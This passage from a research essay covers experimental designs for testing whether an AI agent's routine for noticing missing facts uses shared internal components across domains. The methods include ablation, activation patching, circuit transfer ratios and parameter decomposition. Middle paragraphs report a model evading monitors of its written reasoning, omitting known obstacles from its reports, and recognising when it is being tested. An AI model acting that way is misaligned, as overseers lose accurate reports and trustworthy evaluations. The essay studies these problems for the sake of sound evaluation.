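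The tasks in the two groups also need to be about equally long. An ablation that made every step 1% less reliable would lower the success rate of a 20-step task by about 18% and of a 60-step task by about 45%. If the tasks that need the routine were longer, random damage would hurt them more, and any small difference between the effects of ablating the chosen components and random ones would grow with task length.

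Project length also affects how to interpret the 31-point drop. If a project calls the routine ten times and every call has to succeed, an ablation that makes each call only 8% less reliable lowers the success rate from 56% to about 24%, since $0.56 \times 0.92^{10} \approx 0.24$. So a large effect on long projects doesn't prove that the routine needs these components to run. Researchers would also need to measure how often individual calls succeed.

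Several results would count against reuse, or at least fail to support it. The table illustrates them with further invented success rates, first with the chosen components disabled and then with random ones disabled.

| Tasks that need the routine | Tasks that don't | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 56% | 58%, 58% | The unseen tasks share components for the routine |
| 54%, 56% | 58%, 58% | The components matter only in the domain where researchers found them |
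| 25%, 56% | 27%, 58% | The components do something that almost every task needs |
| 25%, 26% | 27%, 28% | Disabling this much of the network ruins it, whichever part goes |

The second row is the clearest evidence against a shared mechanism, provided that the ablation still seriously impairs performance on new tasks in the original domain. If the intact agent handles missing facts well everywhere, it probably has several mechanisms that do the same job in different domains. Gillen could then be right about how the agent behaves, but the explanation would be closer to mattmacdermott's. The effect might also be large in chemistry and biology but absent in archives, so researchers should report it for each domain and not just as an average.

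If the written predictions fail, the researcher may have found a real mechanism but described it wrongly. For instance, the ablation might damage every task that includes a long document, whether or not a fact is missing. The components would then help the model read, and would have seemed linked to missing facts only because of the tasks the researcher chose.

When the specific effect is large, the transcripts can help show which part of the routine the components serve. After the ablation, the agent may stop looking for missing facts, or it may look for them but misuse what it finds. The researcher can then tell the agent that a fact is missing while keeping the components disabled. If its success rate recovers, the components mainly served to trigger the routine. This test addresses how the agent chooses a step, which adding a vector by hand to induce the step does not.

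Mondorf and colleagues ran the converse test when they kept only one circuit active. *D06 — Cross-Task Transfer*, an entry in a guide to checking claims about circuits, gives a measure for it. If $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the circuits found on tasks A and B, and $M_B$ is performance on task B, the transfer from A to B is

$$T_{A \to B} = \frac{M_B(C_A)}{M_B(C_B)}.$$

The guide treats a ratio above 80% as a sign of a strong shared mechanism, 40% to 80% as partial overlap and below 20% as separate circuits. Transfer can be high in one direction and low in the other, as it was between copying and repeating strings. The guide's thresholds can mislead. If task A's circuit solves 30% of task B's problems and task B's own circuit solves only 35%, the ratio is 86%, although neither circuit does the task well. On questions with two possible answers, a circuit that guesses gets half of them right, so its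 ratio can't fall below 50%. The guide notes that a high ratio doesn't explain why the transfer occurs.

### Ways such a test can mislead

Backup components can hide a real effect. Suppose that when the researcher disables the components for the missing-fact routine, others restore it in four cases out of five. The 31-point effect would shrink to about 6 points, well within the margin of error with 200 tasks. A null result would look like evidence against reuse, even though the routine is so important that the network has more than one copy of it. The researcher can check whether other components contribute more after the ablation, add those to the set and repeat the test. But each addition raises the chance of including something that every task needs, so the researcher must enlarge the random sets to match.

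Ablation can also err in the other direction. Setting a component's output to zero may send later layers an input they never receive in normal use, and the agent may fail because of that input rather than because it needed the component. Ablating randomly chosen components controls for this only if it disturbs the network to a similar degree. Ablating the same number of components isn't enough, because some have much larger outputs than others.

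Activation patching between the two versions of a task disrupts the network less, because it uses values that the network really produces. It also allows a more exact prediction. If the chosen components are given their activations from the version that supplies the fact, an agent working on the version without it should carry on as though it had the fact. That specific mistake would be much better evidence than a general fall in the success rate, which almost any damage can cause.

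An agent's written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind its choices. The agent can write "I should check this" and then not check, or look something up without mentioning any doubt. Researchers should therefore score what the agent does, such as which files it opens and which runs it repeats. They can also delete or rewrite a remark and let the agent continue, to see whether its next action depends on the remark.

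This problem may be getting worse. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the model as better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. OpenAI also found it more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. A tester who inserted an obstacle and read only the agent's final report could wrongly conclude that the agent hadn't noticed it.

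Some models recognise that they are taking a test. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 on an earlier version of its benchmark, the prompt didn't name the benchmark or explain that numbers stood for colours. The model's reasoning used the right colours anyway, so it had probably seen much of the benchmark's material in training. Such a model may have learned habits specific to the test. According to the same safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of knowing when it is being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra.

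When testers insert obstacles, a model that suspects a test may search for traps and find the swapped labels, then overlook a similar fault in ordinary work. Testers can make obstacles rare, but if only one run in ten contains one, they need ten times as many runs to get the same number of obstacles. They can also take accidental faults from real projects and replay the records up to the point where the fault occurred. Neither method helps if the model has learned to treat every tidy, self-contained task as a test. A routine that works only on such tasks would do well on all of these tests but would still be narrower than Gillen's argument requires.

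### How far the tools reach

The behavioural designs already work on projects of any length, if someone can pay for the runs. The combined test is much harder to extend to long projects. With 200 tasks, two groups and three conditions, it needs 1,200 runs, which would cost up to $3.6 million at the $3,000 of model use that Kirgis and colleagues allowed per question. The researchers also need access to the model's internals, which developers of the strongest models don't usually give to outsiders.

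Finding the right components is the other difficulty. Most circuit studies divide a network into attention heads, neurons or layers. Sharkey and colleagues report that a single head or neuron often serves several unrelated functions, so disabling it may remove more than the routine under study. Parameter decomposition instead looks for parts in the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, approximate each matrix of weights by a sum of much simpler matrices,

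$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top,$$

where $U_c$ and $V_c$ are vectors. Each of these subcomponents responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. A second network learns to estimate, for every position in a text, how much each subcomponent matters to the output there. Training pushes towards a description in which only a few matter at any position and the rest can be removed, wholly or partly, in any combination.

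Nobody can try every combination of parts to remove, so earlier versions of the method tried random ones. Bushnaq and colleagues call their method adversarial because it searches for the combinations that do the most damage. Suppose ten parts can all do the same job, and the network fails only when all ten are missing. If each part has an even chance of removal, all ten are removed together on average only once in 1,024 attempts, so random testing would usually class them all as unnecessary. A search for the worst case is much more likely to remove all ten and reveal that the network needs at least one. An ablation test that used parts found this way should be less distorted by hidden backups.

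Because the method doesn't start from a chosen task, it could also reveal subcomponents that matter whenever an agent notices a missing fact, whether in a laboratory or an archive, even if no one was looking for them. Some of the parts that Bushnaq and colleagues found span several attention heads, which a count of shared heads would miss.

However, they applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Phi-4, the model in the experiments with primitive vectors, is about 200 times larger and is still small by current standards. In their demonstration, they edited the smaller model's weights by hand to change how it predicts emoticons. No model of that size can carry out a research project, so there was no research routine for them to find.

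The amount of computation required is one obstacle to using the method on larger models. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey propose a version that needs less. It looks only for the parts of the network that process chosen inputs and assigns everything else to one catch-all component. From a four-block transformer, they extracted a smaller model that handles only CSS, the language that styles web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of a published full decomposition. In a twelve-block network, they disabled and rewired memorised passages with negligible effects on other inputs.

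This targeted method suits the combined test because the researcher could choose prompts in which a fact is missing. But choosing the inputs makes the test partly dependent again on the researcher's idea of the routine. To test for reuse, the inputs would probably have to come from several domains, since the catch-all component could absorb whatever the routine does in any domain left out. CSS and memorised passages are also much simpler than a routine that may run for hours and include several searches.

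Until these methods improve, researchers could study shorter stretches of behaviour. They could cut recorded projects at the points where the agent should start looking for a fact, disable the components and let the model write only its next few hundred tokens. They could also make a second copy of each record with one added sentence that supplies the fact. All 1,200 runs would then be short enough for a small team to do with an open model, and each pair of records would differ only by that sentence, as circuit methods require.

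Such a test covers a single decision about whether to start the routine, but a long project has many. An agent that overlooks a gap 60% of the time still has a 92% chance of catching it at least once in five independent tries, because $1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92$. An ablation that badly impairs single decisions might therefore have little effect on a whole project, and that effect can be measured only in complete runs.
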